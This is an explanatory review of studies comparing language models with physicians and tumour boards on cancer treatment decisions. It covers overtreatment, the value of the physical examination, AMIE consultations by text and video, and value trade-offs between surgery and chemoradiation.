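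Using a statistical method, Yang and colleagues then found that liver function best predicted the physicians' choices, while features of the tumour best predicted the models' choices. Physicians avoided curative treatment for early cancers if the liver was too weak to withstand it. When patients with advanced cancers had livers that still worked well, physicians often treated the tumour directly, although guidelines recommended drugs that act on the whole body.

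The models had the liver results and seem not to have used them, but some of their emphasis on the tumour came from the prompt. Yang and colleagues had told them to follow the guidelines and name exactly one treatment per patient. The models also worked through a spreadsheet of patients instead of individual case summaries. The physicians had information that the registry lacked, such as where in the liver the tumour lay and how close it was to blood vessels.

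The survival figures are just as hard to interpret. After adjusting for other differences that the registry recorded, the death rate among patients with early cancer was 26% lower when their treatment matched GPT-4o's choice, but among those with advanced cancer it was 65% higher. However, physicians had reserved local treatment for the patients with advanced cancer who had the healthiest livers and would probably have lived longer anyway. The models in this study are also old, so the result is best read as a warning about how to write the prompt and which facts to check.

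*Benchmark-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini in Radiation Oncology* includes a smaller test on a patient much like the constructed one, with lung cancer that had spread within the chest and a Karnofsky score of 60. The Karnofsky scale is an alternative to ECOG that runs from 0 to 100, and a patient at 60 needs occasional help. Both models correctly noted that such a patient generally can't have chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, and suggested giving them one after the other or using radiotherapy alone.

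The models used the patient's weakness only to choose among treatments. According to the guidelines the study cites, the doctor should first find out why the patient is weak, because weakness caused by the cancer may be reversible, while another illness may rule out treatment meant to cure. The models gave this question too little priority. An experiment that checked only whether the plan changed would not have detected this problem.

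As models learn more medicine, errors of this kind make up a larger share of their mistakes. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong diagnoses by cause. Missing knowledge explained 19% of GPT-3.5's errors and 32% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but no more than about 4% for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 90% of the errors by those three stronger models came from ignoring or misreading clues. These models also date from 2024 or earlier, but the failure to discuss the aneurysm in Split is a more recent error of the same kind.

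### Overtreatment

If a model gives too little weight to the patient's condition, it would probably recommend too much treatment. Konzmann and colleagues review three studies that seem to confirm this, all with models that are now out of date. Tini and colleagues tested GPT-4 on brain tumours. It agreed with specialists about clear-cut cases of glioblastoma, a fast-growing type, but tended to overtreat in the "grey zone" where the right course was uncertain. Konzmann and colleagues call this a "when in doubt, treat" approach. Umihanic and colleagues found that many of the model's disagreements with the board arose from frailty or a lack of local resources. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's recommendations for cancer patients in intensive care were less feasible and less appropriate than physicians'.

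The three findings don't all have the same cause. Umihanic and colleagues' result came from missing context, because their prompt left out the frailty and the local shortages. The brain tumour result is better evidence of a leaning towards treatment, because the problem appeared when the case itself left the decision open. Intensive care patients are so ill that almost any plan for the cancer depends on whether they can survive it, so a model should not start from the cancer guideline.

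This tendency partly persists in newer models, such as the reasoning models in Split that proposed stronger treatment before anyone had confirmed the stage. But not all models show it. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* covers bulges in the brain's arteries that have not burst, which doctors may either operate on or monitor. ChatGPT and Gemini tended to favour treatment, while Claude was more cautious, and each gave almost the same answers when asked again.

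A model can also recommend too little treatment. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* covers 17 patients, 15 of whom the board wanted to treat with curative intent. Google's gemma-3-12b recommended this for 14 patients and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for only 10. If the board was right, at least five patients would have missed an attempt at cure had their doctors followed gpt-oss-20b.

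Hospitals therefore can't correct for overtreatment by assuming that every model is too aggressive. Even models from the same company may differ. Gemini favoured treatment in the artery study but was among the more cautious models in Basu's two cases. Each model's tendency towards or away from treatment has to be measured for each disease, in a sample that includes both frail and fit patients.

### The board's own summary

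Defenders of the models can argue that tumour boards also work from summaries. In Dogan and colleagues' study in Turkey, the board and GPT-4o had largely the same written information, including examination findings, comorbidities and performance status, but only the board could see the scans.

Dogan and colleagues attribute the disagreements to facts the model did not consider, such as the patient's quality of life and likelihood of keeping to the treatment. They list neither among the items in the model's file. Yet the reasons they give for particular disagreements are about the tumour. In one patient, it had grown into blood vessels and surgeons could not remove it. In another, it was blocking the stomach, so the board wanted to operate first. Patient context may have explained other disagreements, but they do not show that it did.

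The reply is strongest when the patient's own doctor is absent from the meeting, as often happened in the French study. Models can also notice something the board has overlooked. For one of the 17 patients in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, gemma-3-12b pointed out an incidental finding on a scan that no one had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.

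When the patient's doctor or nurse is present and speaks up, the board can get answers in seconds that aren't in any document. A model can do the same only if someone has set it up to ask questions and someone is there to answer them. The board's advantage over the summary therefore depends heavily on who attends and whether the other members let the nurse speak.

### Which failures a better record, prompt or question would cure

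A fuller record would help when somebody already knows the missing facts. If the referral form asked about frailty, travelling time and who depends on the patient, the board and the model would both plan better, and much of the disagreement that Umihanic and colleagues found might disappear. A fuller record would do little to change the Korean result, where liver function was already in the data. Longer records could even worsen results if the important sentence is one among hundreds.

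Better prompts seem to help models gather facts more than weigh them. In Tübingen, models scored well on clinical context when prompted to look for it. MAI-DxO's instructions led o3 to ask about hand sanitiser. Basu's prompts, by contrast, barely changed how much a stated preference affected the advice. Researchers could still try prompting models to consider whether the patient can tolerate and complete treatment before considering which treatment suits the tumour. The lung cancer patient with a Karnofsky score of 60 would be a good test case.

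A follow-up question can obtain information that neither the form nor the prompt covered, if someone can answer it. The gatekeeper in the MAI-DxO test always could, but a doctor who has only the referral letter would have to telephone the patient or wait until the next appointment. Weiner and colleagues' recordings showed that doctors often fail to ask even when they are face to face with the patient. A model that raised the question before the appointment might help, because the doctor would arrive knowing what to ask.

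Some facts are not in any record because nobody has found them out. The constructed patient may not have told anyone that he stops for breath in the car park, perhaps because he thinks it is normal at 78. Rewording the prompt will not extract this from his file. Better forms would capture it only if somebody asked him and he answered accurately.

Patients' preferences are a further problem because they may form or change only after the meeting. A line in the summary that the patient "wants everything done" may record what he said before anyone mentioned six weeks of daily treatment. He may agree to all thirty trips, then change his mind when he tries to find someone to sit with his wife.

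## What examining the patient adds and what models can observe

How much a model misses by not examining the patient depends on how often an examination changes the plan and how much of the examination can be done with a camera, microphone or other instrument.

### How often an examination settles the diagnosis

Doctors have been trying since the 1970s to measure how much each part of a consultation contributes to diagnosis. Benseñor (2003), in *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?*, summarised the best-known attempts. In studies from Britain, the United States and India, the patient's history led to the diagnosis in 76% to 83% of cases, the examination in another 8% to 12%, and laboratory tests in 9% to 13%. In another British study, with 630 patients, the figure for history was only 56%.

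These figures are encouraging for models that work from text, since a patient can type a history. But doctors take the history first, so the examination is credited only with diagnoses that the history had not settled. The American researchers also found that examinations and tests helped doctors rule out other diseases and made them more confident.

Results from sicker patients are mixed. Paley, Zornitzki and Cohen (2011) found in *Utility of clinical examination in the diagnosis of emergency department patients* that doctors could correctly diagnose four in five patients admitted from an emergency department using the history, an examination and basic tests. According to The Hospitalist, the history, the examination or both accounted for about 60% of the correct diagnoses, but the study involved only one resident physician. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy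 in Hospitalized Medical Patients* describes Leuppi and colleagues' study of 243 patients with chest symptoms. The history gave the right diagnosis in 41% of cases, and adding an examination did not improve accuracy.

*Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* instead looked at whether the examination had changed the patient's care. The author reviewed the charts of 100 patients admitted to one hospital service over 28 days and picked out 37 with findings that might have been pivotal. A panel accepted 26 of these. In seven patients, other tests would probably not have revealed the problem in time. The sample is small and all the patients were the author's own, but one in four is a much higher proportion than the outpatient studies would suggest.

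Neither kind of study measures exactly what a tumour board needs. A biopsy usually establishes that a patient has cancer and which type. The examination matters more for judging how far the cancer has spread and how much treatment the patient can withstand.

### Harm from examinations that nobody did

*Diagnostic Errors and the Bedside Clinical Examination* (Clark, Derakhshan and Desai, 2018) cites systematic reviews in which poor history taking and examination caused the largest share of diagnostic errors, and possibly most of them. Junior doctors in *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents* also traced their errors mainly to the history, the examination and their own evaluation. But American physicians in an earlier study blamed testing for 44% of errors and the clinician's assessment for 32%. The share attributed to the examination therefore depends partly on how researchers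 classify errors.

The largest collection of such cases cited here is in Verghese, Charlton and colleagues (2015), *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors*. They asked physicians for first-hand accounts of oversights and received 208 that met their criteria. In 63% of the cases, nobody performed the relevant examination. In 14%, a physician found the sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11%, a physician missed the sign or didn't look for it. The oversight led to a missed or delayed diagnosis in 76% of cases, absent or delayed treatment in 42% and unnecessary treatment in 18%. Most often, two physicians missed the same finding.

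These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often it does, because nobody counted the skipped examinations that made no difference. Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam* reports that the survey went to 5,000 physicians. They chose which stories to tell, and people tend to remember dramatic mistakes.

The full list of missed findings in Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) includes more than twenty cancers. One patient had a rectal cancer protruding from the body, but nobody had done a rectal examination. Another had anal cancer that a doctor had mistaken for haemorrhoids. A third had obvious signs of heart failure, but the doctor had diagnosed bronchitis. A similar mistake could explain the constructed patient's breathlessness.

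Most of these failures were human, and they weaken the argument that keeping a doctor in charge guarantees an examination. A language model might help by suggesting what to examine. In *A large language model-guided approach to the focused physical exam*, a study by Rao, Rivera and colleagues that involved no patients, three physicians graded GPT-4's advice for 19 common complaints and gave it an average of 3.89 out of 5 for overall quality. The advice was detailed but sometimes left out basics such as pulse and temperature.

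### Findings that change a cancer plan

A surgeon who examines a rectal tumour with a finger can feel whether it moves freely or is stuck to surrounding tissue, and how close it is to the muscle that keeps the bowel closed. A fixed tumour is harder to remove completely, which may be a reason for treatment before surgery. Removing a very low tumour may mean a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste. Magnetic resonance imaging now shows much of this too, so a model that has a good scan report may lose little. The physical examination matters most when its findings contradict the scan or when nobody has ordered a scan.

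A doctor can check for swollen lymph nodes above the collarbone in seconds, and finding them can change a lung cancer patient's plan. Doctors missed them in at least two of the cases on Stanford Medicine 25's list. If the constructed patient had cancer in such a node, his cancer would be stage IIIB instead of IIIA, and surgeons would not normally operate. Scans often show these nodes too, but a doctor who can feel one can usually sample it with a needle through the skin, which may establish the stage without a more invasive test.

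To examine a patient with cancer of the larynx, a specialist passes a thin camera through the nose and watches the vocal cords while the patient speaks. If the tumour has stopped a cord from moving, it is at a more advanced stage. Radiotherapy or laser surgery alone might have been enough for a less advanced tumour, but this one may need chemotherapy with radiotherapy, or removal of the larynx. One patient on the Stanford list was hoarse because of a mass in the larynx, but doctors had blamed asthma. Somebody has to insert the camera, but a model could in principle interpret the video.

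Other useful signs need no instrument. A clinician who walks with the constructed patient from the waiting room will see him stop for breath, and may notice swollen ankles when he takes off his shoes. These observations help the clinician judge whether he can withstand six weeks of combined treatment. A case summary usually reduces them to a single number, his performance status.

### How far clinicians agree on performance status

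Clinicians can give the same patient different ECOG performance status scores. In *How do clinicians rate patient's performance status using the ECOG performance scale?* (Datta, Ghosal and colleagues, 2019), 72 doctors and nurses at a cancer hospital in Kolkata rated 12 written cases with the scale in front of them. Three oncologists had agreed on a reference grade for each case, and between 19% and 57% of the clinicians chose it, depending on the case.

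All the clinicians had read the same words, so they disagreed about how to apply the scale rather than about what they had seen. They also gave better grades to patients with likeable traits, such as an elderly man who looks after his grandchildren, and worse grades to women. A clinician who admired the constructed patient for looking after his wife might rate him as fitter than he is. Datta and colleagues point out that this matters in team meetings, where treatment may depend on a second-hand description.

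Studies of real patients generally find better agreement, though still far from perfect. Blagden, Charman and colleagues (2003), in *Performance status score*, compared the grades 98 people with lung cancer gave themselves with the grades their oncologists gave them. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.45. The oncologists' grades predicted survival only slightly better than the patients' own. *Patient reported outcomes can improve performance status assessment* cites a study of 206 people with advanced lung cancer in which weighted kappas between patients, nurses and oncologists ranged from 0.53 to 0.63.

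Observers tend to agree more about performance status when patients are fit. *Moving beyond Karnofsky and ECOG Performance Status Assessments with New Technologies* cites a study in which observers gave the same ECOG grade in 90% to 92% of cases, but the patients were functioning well overall. *Performance status assessment in cancer patients. An inter-observer variability study* found less agreement about patients in worse condition, whose treatment depends most on the rating.

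A model cannot tell from "ECOG performance status 1" that another clinician would have written 2. It might do better if the summary included the observation behind the grade. If the summary recorded that the patient stops for breath between the car park and the clinic, the model could flag the grade as doubtful, and so could a surgeon on the tumour board who had never met him.

### Notes of examinations that may not have happened

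Clinical notes may also record examinations that did not take place. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 consultations in the United States. The doctors thought the researchers were timing their work. The observers recorded which parts of the body each doctor examined, and the researchers compared these records with the doctors' notes. They could confirm only 53% of the documented examinations that an observer could have seen.

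Errors were more common in records of examinations that were less relevant to the patient's symptoms. Among patients with abdominal or urinary symptoms, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region (5%), compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Among patients with chest pain or breathlessness, they could not confirm 4 of 38 recorded heart and lung examinations (11%). American payment rules rewarded long notes at the time, and many record systems could fill in normal findings automatically. Three other doctors withdrew their data after learning the study's purpose, so the true rate might have been higher or lower.

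*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* found a similar problem using video recordings of 49 appointments at American veterans' clinics. Nearly half of the notes referred to information or observations that reviewers could not verify, and the notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised themselves.

For cancer, a reassuring finding may therefore be less reliable than an alarming one. A doctor who writes "hard lump above the left collarbone" has almost certainly felt it, but "no enlarged lymph nodes" may come from a template, especially if the patient came about something else. A model that treats both findings as equally reliable could be overconfident in its plan. Board members may know which colleagues examine patients carefully, but often they also have only the written finding.

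Sometimes the sign is missing from the notes altogether. *The relevance of clinical skills in an era of large language models* (Faustinella, Nguyen and Liaw, 2025) describes a 67-year-old man with five months of abdominal pain, vomiting, tiredness and weight loss. Several clinicians had missed his darkened skin, a classic sign of Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little hormone. ChatGPT ranked Addison's disease last of eight possible diagnoses when the researchers gave it a list of his symptoms, and first when they added the darkened skin.

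The change shows how much one visible sign can matter, but the comparison made the sign seem more necessary than it was. The man's records also contained abnormal test results that pointed to Addison's disease, which the researchers left out of both requests. A model given the full record might have suggested the disease without anyone noticing his skin.

### A text conversation before the appointment

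*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how a model manages without an examination. It studied Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a system built on Gemini models that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses and plans. One hundred patients of a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched each conversation, ready to step in if it became unsafe, and never had to stop one.

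The researchers analysed the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician. Eight weeks later, they used the patients' charts to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 90% of cases and had ranked it first in 56%. Three physicians also graded AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans for each patient, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

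Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could read the patient's medical record, hear the patient's tone of voice and examine anyone who came in person. They also received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the appointment. In 57% of the surveys completed by clinicians who had read this material, the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study therefore compared AMIE alone with clinicians who often had AMIE's help.

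Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE considered more diseases because it had limited information, and so proposed less practical and more expensive tests. This is plausible, since a doctor who presses on a painful abdomen and finds it soft may cancel a scan that a cautious system would order. But the study can't separate the effect of the examination from the effects of the record and the clinicians' knowledge of how their own clinic works. To isolate the examination's effect, an experiment would need to give AMIE the record without the examination findings, then add the findings and see whether the plan improved.

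The apparent equality in diagnosis is also uncertain. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list. The graders offered a guess about the source of a plan in 84% of cases, and the published figures imply that about 70% of those guesses were right, so the blinding was imperfect. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, pregnancies and mental health problems, and none of the patients had come for a cancer treatment plan.

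Even so, the result counts against the strong claim that a model can do nothing useful without physically examining the patient. If that were true, AMIE's plans should have been clearly less safe, but the graders did not find that they were. A study of 98 patients could still have missed a small difference in safety or a rare, serious harm.

### Examination by video

A later version of AMIE can see and hear the patient. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) tested it with fifteen professional actors, who played patients in 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario took place three times, once with AMIE on video, once with AMIE by text, and once with one of ten primary care physicians on video. Twenty other physicians graded the consultations.

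The video system has three components. The first talks with the patient and processes only the last five seconds of video so it can reply quickly. The second analyzes longer stretches of audio and video and keeps a list of signs such as a cough or a limp. The third chooses what to ask or examine next. For example, it might ask the patient to close their eyes and raise both arms to check whether one drifts downwards, which can be a sign of a stroke.

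AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 91% of scenarios, compared with 77% for the physicians. It also scored higher for treatment planning (79% against 67%). The gap was widest for observation and examination, where AMIE earned 74% of the available points and the physicians 47%. For guiding patients through an examination, the scores were 72% and 39%. Consultations took about nine minutes in both groups.

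These results show that a model can observe a patient, but they are weaker evidence that AMIE examines patients better than a doctor does. The physicians tended to ask questions where AMIE asked the patient to move, bend or press, perhaps because they were used to examining people in person. The scoring also rewarded use of the video, and Nagda and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how much these extra manoeuvres help patients.

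The text version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, scored lower than the video version for observation but about the same for diagnosis and for the appropriateness of its plans. Nagda and colleagues note that the scenarios did not require vision, and that asking a question can often make up for a missed sign. The constructed patient's breathlessness might be an exception, because he has not mentioned it and may deny it when asked.

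The use of actors also limits the results. Actors make a limp visible to the examiner, whereas real patients often hide or compensate for a weakness. Actors also can't produce a swollen lymph node, a heart murmur or a yellowing eye, so the researchers chose conditions that people can act. They left out skin disease, children, hospital inpatients and any examination that would invade the patient's privacy. The actors were 20 to 75 years old, all younger than the constructed patient, and few were elderly.

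Verghese and colleagues estimated that more careful examination of the skin, abdomen, groin, and genital and urinary area could have prevented half of the oversights they reported. The video study covered abdominal complaints but left out much of the rest. It excluded the kind of examination that breast, rectal, anal and testicular cancers require.

AMIE also missed things that a camera can show. In separate automated tests with short clips, it scored 88% for recognising signs of pain, but 54% for problems with balance and walking, 24% for tremor and 3% for nystagmus, a flickering movement of the eyes. During one consultation, a patient moved the wrong knee and AMIE did not detect the mistake. Sometimes it detected a problem, such as poor sound, but did not act on it.

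Models' difficulty in seeing nystagmus could be dangerous. Verghese and McGee, in *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine*, describe three checks of a dizzy patient's eyes that make a stroke very unlikely if all three results are reassuring. One of them depends on how the nystagmus behaves. A system that can't see nystagmus can't safely perform that check, although it could still send the patient to someone who can. This is a problem of perception that newer models may well solve.

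Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE cannot feel an enlarged spleen, check for deep abdominal rigidity or look at the back of the eye. A doctor on a video call cannot do these things either, so comparing the two leaves out the main advantage of meeting in person.

### Instruments in place of hands

Doctors have used instruments to examine patients for two centuries, from the stethoscope in 1816 to today's pocket ultrasound scanners. Verghese and McGee treat these instruments as part of the examination, not a replacement for it. Many of the newer instruments produce recordings that a model can analyse.

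Their chapter shows which signs would help show whether the constructed patient has heart failure. It gives likelihood ratios for raised pressure in the left side of the heart in patients with chest pain and breathlessness. A likelihood ratio compares how common a sign is in people with a condition and in people without it. A sign with a ratio above 1 makes the condition more likely, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio near 1 barely changes the likelihood.

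| Sign | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck veins stay swollen while someone presses on the abdomen | 8.0 | 0.3 | A hand on the abdomen and a view of the neck |
| Heartbeat felt outside its normal place on the chest | 5.8 | Not useful | A hand on the chest |
| Resting heart rate above 100 | 5.5 | Not useful | A finger on the pulse or a watch |
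| An extra (third) heart sound | 3.9 | 0.8 | A stethoscope |
| Crackling sounds in the lungs | Not useful | Not useful | A stethoscope |

To apply a ratio, a doctor converts the probability to odds, multiplies by the ratio and converts back. If the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the man has heart failure, the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. If his neck veins stay swollen when the doctor presses on his abdomen, the odds become 0.43 × 8.0 = 3.4, a probability of 77%. If they do not, the probability falls to 11%. These numbers are only illustrative, because his lung disease may make the signs less reliable, but they show how a few seconds of examination could determine what to investigate next.

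A smart watch could measure his heart rate, and an electronic stethoscope could record the extra heart sound. But even perfect detection of lung crackles would barely help the model answer this question. The most informative sign in the table requires someone to press on his abdomen, which a nurse could do while a camera filmed his neck. An ultrasound scan of the heart would give more direct evidence if someone held the probe correctly.

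Doctors' examinations are also an imperfect standard. Verghese and McGee report that doctors agree well about some signs but agree so poorly about others, such as liver size estimated by tapping, that they should stop using those signs. *FAMULATUR PLUS* cites a study in which only 37% of physicians detected a narrowed heart valve by listening. Instruments could therefore outperform many doctors at particular tasks.

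Wearable sensors could also help assess performance status. A step counter worn for two weeks would measure how much the constructed patient walks, unaffected by what he reports or how much his doctor likes him. It would not show why he walks so little, which might be because he is breathless or because he is afraid to leave his wife alone.

### How much of the claim still holds

Models can now do some of what an examiner does. They can watch a patient walk, listen to a cough and direct a simple examination, at least when the patient is an actor and the sign is fairly obvious. They do not yet do this reliably for subtle signs, and the AMIE studies did not test it on frail people with cancer.

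A model still needs someone else to press, feel, insert a camera or place a probe, but that person need not plan the treatment. Once a surgeon has recorded that a rectal tumour is fixed, a model can use the finding as readily as a board member who has never met the patient. However, the examiner has to decide what to look for, and may find something nobody asked them to check, such as a lump in the neck of a man who came about his breathing.

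The need to examine patients by touch is therefore a strong reason for a competent clinician to examine the patient before anyone settles the plan, and to record what they found and what they did not check. It is a much weaker reason to prefer a board's plan to a model's when both work from the same notes.

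## Simulated tumour boards and trade-offs between specialties

Even after a clinician has examined the constructed patient, learned about his wife and put everything into the case summary, the specialists may disagree about his treatment. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether his lungs could cope with an operation, and a test result can settle them. Others are about which outcome matters more, and these can continue after everyone has accepted the same figures. The claim that models handle trade-offs badly covers both kinds of disagreement, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

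### A trade-off in numbers

Suppose the man turns out to be fit enough for either surgery or chemoradiation (chemotherapy and radiotherapy together). The surgeon expects 55% of patients like him to be alive five years after surgery, with lasting breathlessness in 40% of those survivors. The radiation oncologist expects 48% to be alive five years after chemoradiation, with lasting breathlessness in 10% of those survivors. The figures are fictional, and both specialists accept all of them.

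Surgery offers the better chance of survival, and chemoradiation makes impairment much less likely. To compare them, give life in full health a value of 1, death a value of 0, and life with the impairment a value of w. The average value of each treatment at five years is then:

Surgery: 0.55 × (0.6 + 0.4w) = 0.33 + 0.22w

Chemoradiation: 0.48 × (0.9 + 0.1w) = 0.432 + 0.048w

Surgery scores higher when 0.172w is greater than 0.102, that is, when w is above about 0.59. A man who spends most of the day reading might set w at 0.8, which gives surgery 0.51 and chemoradiation 0.47. But the constructed patient cooks for his wife and washes her. If breathlessness would stop him from doing this, he might set w at 0.4, and chemoradiation would score higher, at 0.45 to surgery's 0.42.

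Better medical knowledge changes the threshold but doesn't determine a patient's w. If a new trial raised the expected survival after surgery to 58%, surgery would be better for any w above 0.46, and a man whose w is 0.4 should still choose chemoradiation. With the other figures unchanged, surgery would be better for every w from 0 to 1 only if five-year survival after surgery were above 72%, and worse for every w if it were below 48%. Between those figures, the choice depends on the patient's w. A model that had read every trial might estimate all four percentages better than the specialists, but it would still have to ask the man about w or assume a value for him.

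One way decision researchers estimate w is the standard gamble, in which a person imagines living with the impairment and names the highest risk of immediate death they would accept for a treatment that would otherwise restore full health. If the man would accept a risk of up to 30%, his w is 0.7. People find such questions hard, and the calculation leaves out a lot, including when the deaths occur and what the treatment itself is like. But even if nobody discusses w, on these figures anyone who recommends surgery has in effect put it above 0.59, and anyone who recommends chemoradiation has put it below.

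### The values behind a model's advice

Researchers can estimate a model's priorities from the choices it makes. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* with 50 written dilemmas, each offering two medically reasonable recommendations. One was whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or keep them in hospital involuntarily. A language model drafted 110 cases, and physicians rejected 60. Each option was labelled by whether it promoted or violated four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the individual's good against the public's). Twelve models answered each case ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. The researchers estimated how much weight each principle had in the choices.

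Autonomy accounted for 43.7% of the total weight in the physicians' choices, but only 6.1% to 12.8% in those of GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of variation among individual physicians. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model shares its doctors' priorities.

The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels, and the new labels changed the top principle for six of the twelve models. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less, so the finding that GPT-5.2 differs from this panel is more reliable than any particular percentage. The panel was a convenience sample, mainly from academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere may have different priorities.

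The models were much more predictable than the panel. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians agreed on the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the physicians. However, this compares one model's repeated answers with single answers from 25 physicians, any one of whom might have been just as consistent. Even so, a model that serves a whole hospital system would apply the same priorities to every patient, whereas patients today can see another doctor. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture".

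A doctor could not easily detect a model's priorities from its explanations, which on average mentioned 86% of the relevant principles, counting both sides equally. Basu found a similar gap between explanations and advice. But models can respond to values. When Chandak and colleagues reversed the sentences carrying a case's ethical content, three models changed their recommendation 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when they only reworded those sentences.

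A prompt can also shift a model's priorities. Basu, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, asked a model to consider one case from the standpoints of different parties and got different assessments of risk and benefit. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who worked on both studies, wants much more data on what clinicians would choose, and in *The Human Values Project* (2025) he calls for an international effort to collect it. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* lists rural India and Chinese and American cities among the places where the project would compare models with local decisions. Kohane also led a proposal to label clinical AI tools with the priorities built into them, which is summarised in the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* A label might show that a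 model tends to assume a high w, but the doctor would still have to find out this patient's w.

### Twenty-one boards and the same five patients

Human tumour boards also settle trade-offs differently from one another. *The sarcoma ring trial* (Roohani, Handtke and colleagues, 2025) measured this by sending the same five cases of soft tissue sarcoma to the boards of 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria. None of the tumours had spread to distant organs. The main question was which treatments to combine with surgery, and in what order.

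The most common plan was supported by 14%, 62%, 33%, 52% and 10% of the boards in the five cases. In the fifth case, a tumour behind the knee, the 21 boards produced 18 different plans. Some of these differed only in whether a treatment came before or after the operation, or in whether the board added hyperthermia, which heats the tumour. Even with such plans grouped together, only a third of the boards supported the most popular approach. The evidence on these rare tumours is limited and centres have their own customs, so the disagreement need not reflect different values.

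In *The imitation game*, Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025) gave the same cases to four models. They prompted each model to act as a panel of at least five German sarcoma experts and described the roles, including surgeon, radiologist and pathologist. They asked each model 21 times per case, to match the 21 boards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usual answer matched the boards' most common plan in three of the five cases, OpenAI's o1 in two, and DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 in one each.

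The average board itself chose the most common plan in only a little over a third of the cases, so these results are not as poor as they seem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose that plan more often than the average board, and o1 about as often. Five cases are too few to rank the models or the boards, and the most common plan is not necessarily the best.

Some of the models' disagreements with the tumour boards were worrying. In the first case, three of the four models usually recommended surgery with radiotherapy and no chemotherapy, a combination that none of the 21 boards chose. For the tumour behind the knee, DeepSeek-R1 named amputation as the best alternative treatment in 18 of 21 attempts, although German guidelines require doctors to explore every way of saving the limb first. A patient would want to weigh the loss of a leg when choosing a treatment.

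Asking one model 21 times does not reproduce the range of views among 21 boards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same plan every time in all five cases, partly because the researchers had set its temperature to zero. The models are also old, and they were given only two or three images per case, while the boards had complete scans. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but the boards' disagreement will remain a problem for any test that treats one board's decision as correct.

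### Recordings of real meetings

*OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test so far. It draws on 219 recorded meetings from YouTube, with 611 cases and 19,157 contributions from specialists in ten roles. *MTBBench*, an earlier set for testing models on cancer care, had 66 cases, and its developers wrote the questions from case descriptions instead of taking them from real meetings.

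In one of the recorded cases, the board corrected itself. An early proposal was to give a man with prostate cancer more radiotherapy to the prostate bed, the area where the prostate had been. The radiation oncologist then identified an earlier dose of 71.8 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), which meant a second course could badly damage the bladder and bowel. The board dropped the plan and, after 32 contributions, settled on monitoring. The next step would depend on the doubling time of his PSA, a protein in the blood that usually rises as prostate cancer grows.

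The earlier dose settled this disagreement without anyone having to decide what the man valued most. A single model could have raised the same objection if the dose was in the record and the model checked for it. When values conflict, however, there may be no fact that settles the disagreement.

To turn the recordings into a test, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to extract a summary, the slides, the questions members asked each other and the board's conclusion. They removed anything the board could not have known at the time, such as the findings of an operation it was still considering. They set aside 184 cases for testing and used most of the others for training.

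In the first task, a model plays one specialist and answers a question that specialist was asked in the meeting. Li, Ge and colleagues tested nine models, all open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 3.43 out of 5 for matching the specialist's answer. A 3 means the answer has the right general direction but loses an important condition or reason, and a 4 means it preserves the core meaning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a critical error in 5.6% of its answers and an unsupported claim in 11.8%. It received only one-line captions of the slides, not the images.

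The nine models averaged 3.30 on questions that asked them to clarify a point but 2.75 on those that asked them to recommend a treatment, where most trade-offs arise. The strongest proprietary models were not tested on this task, so 3.43 is not the limit of what models can do.

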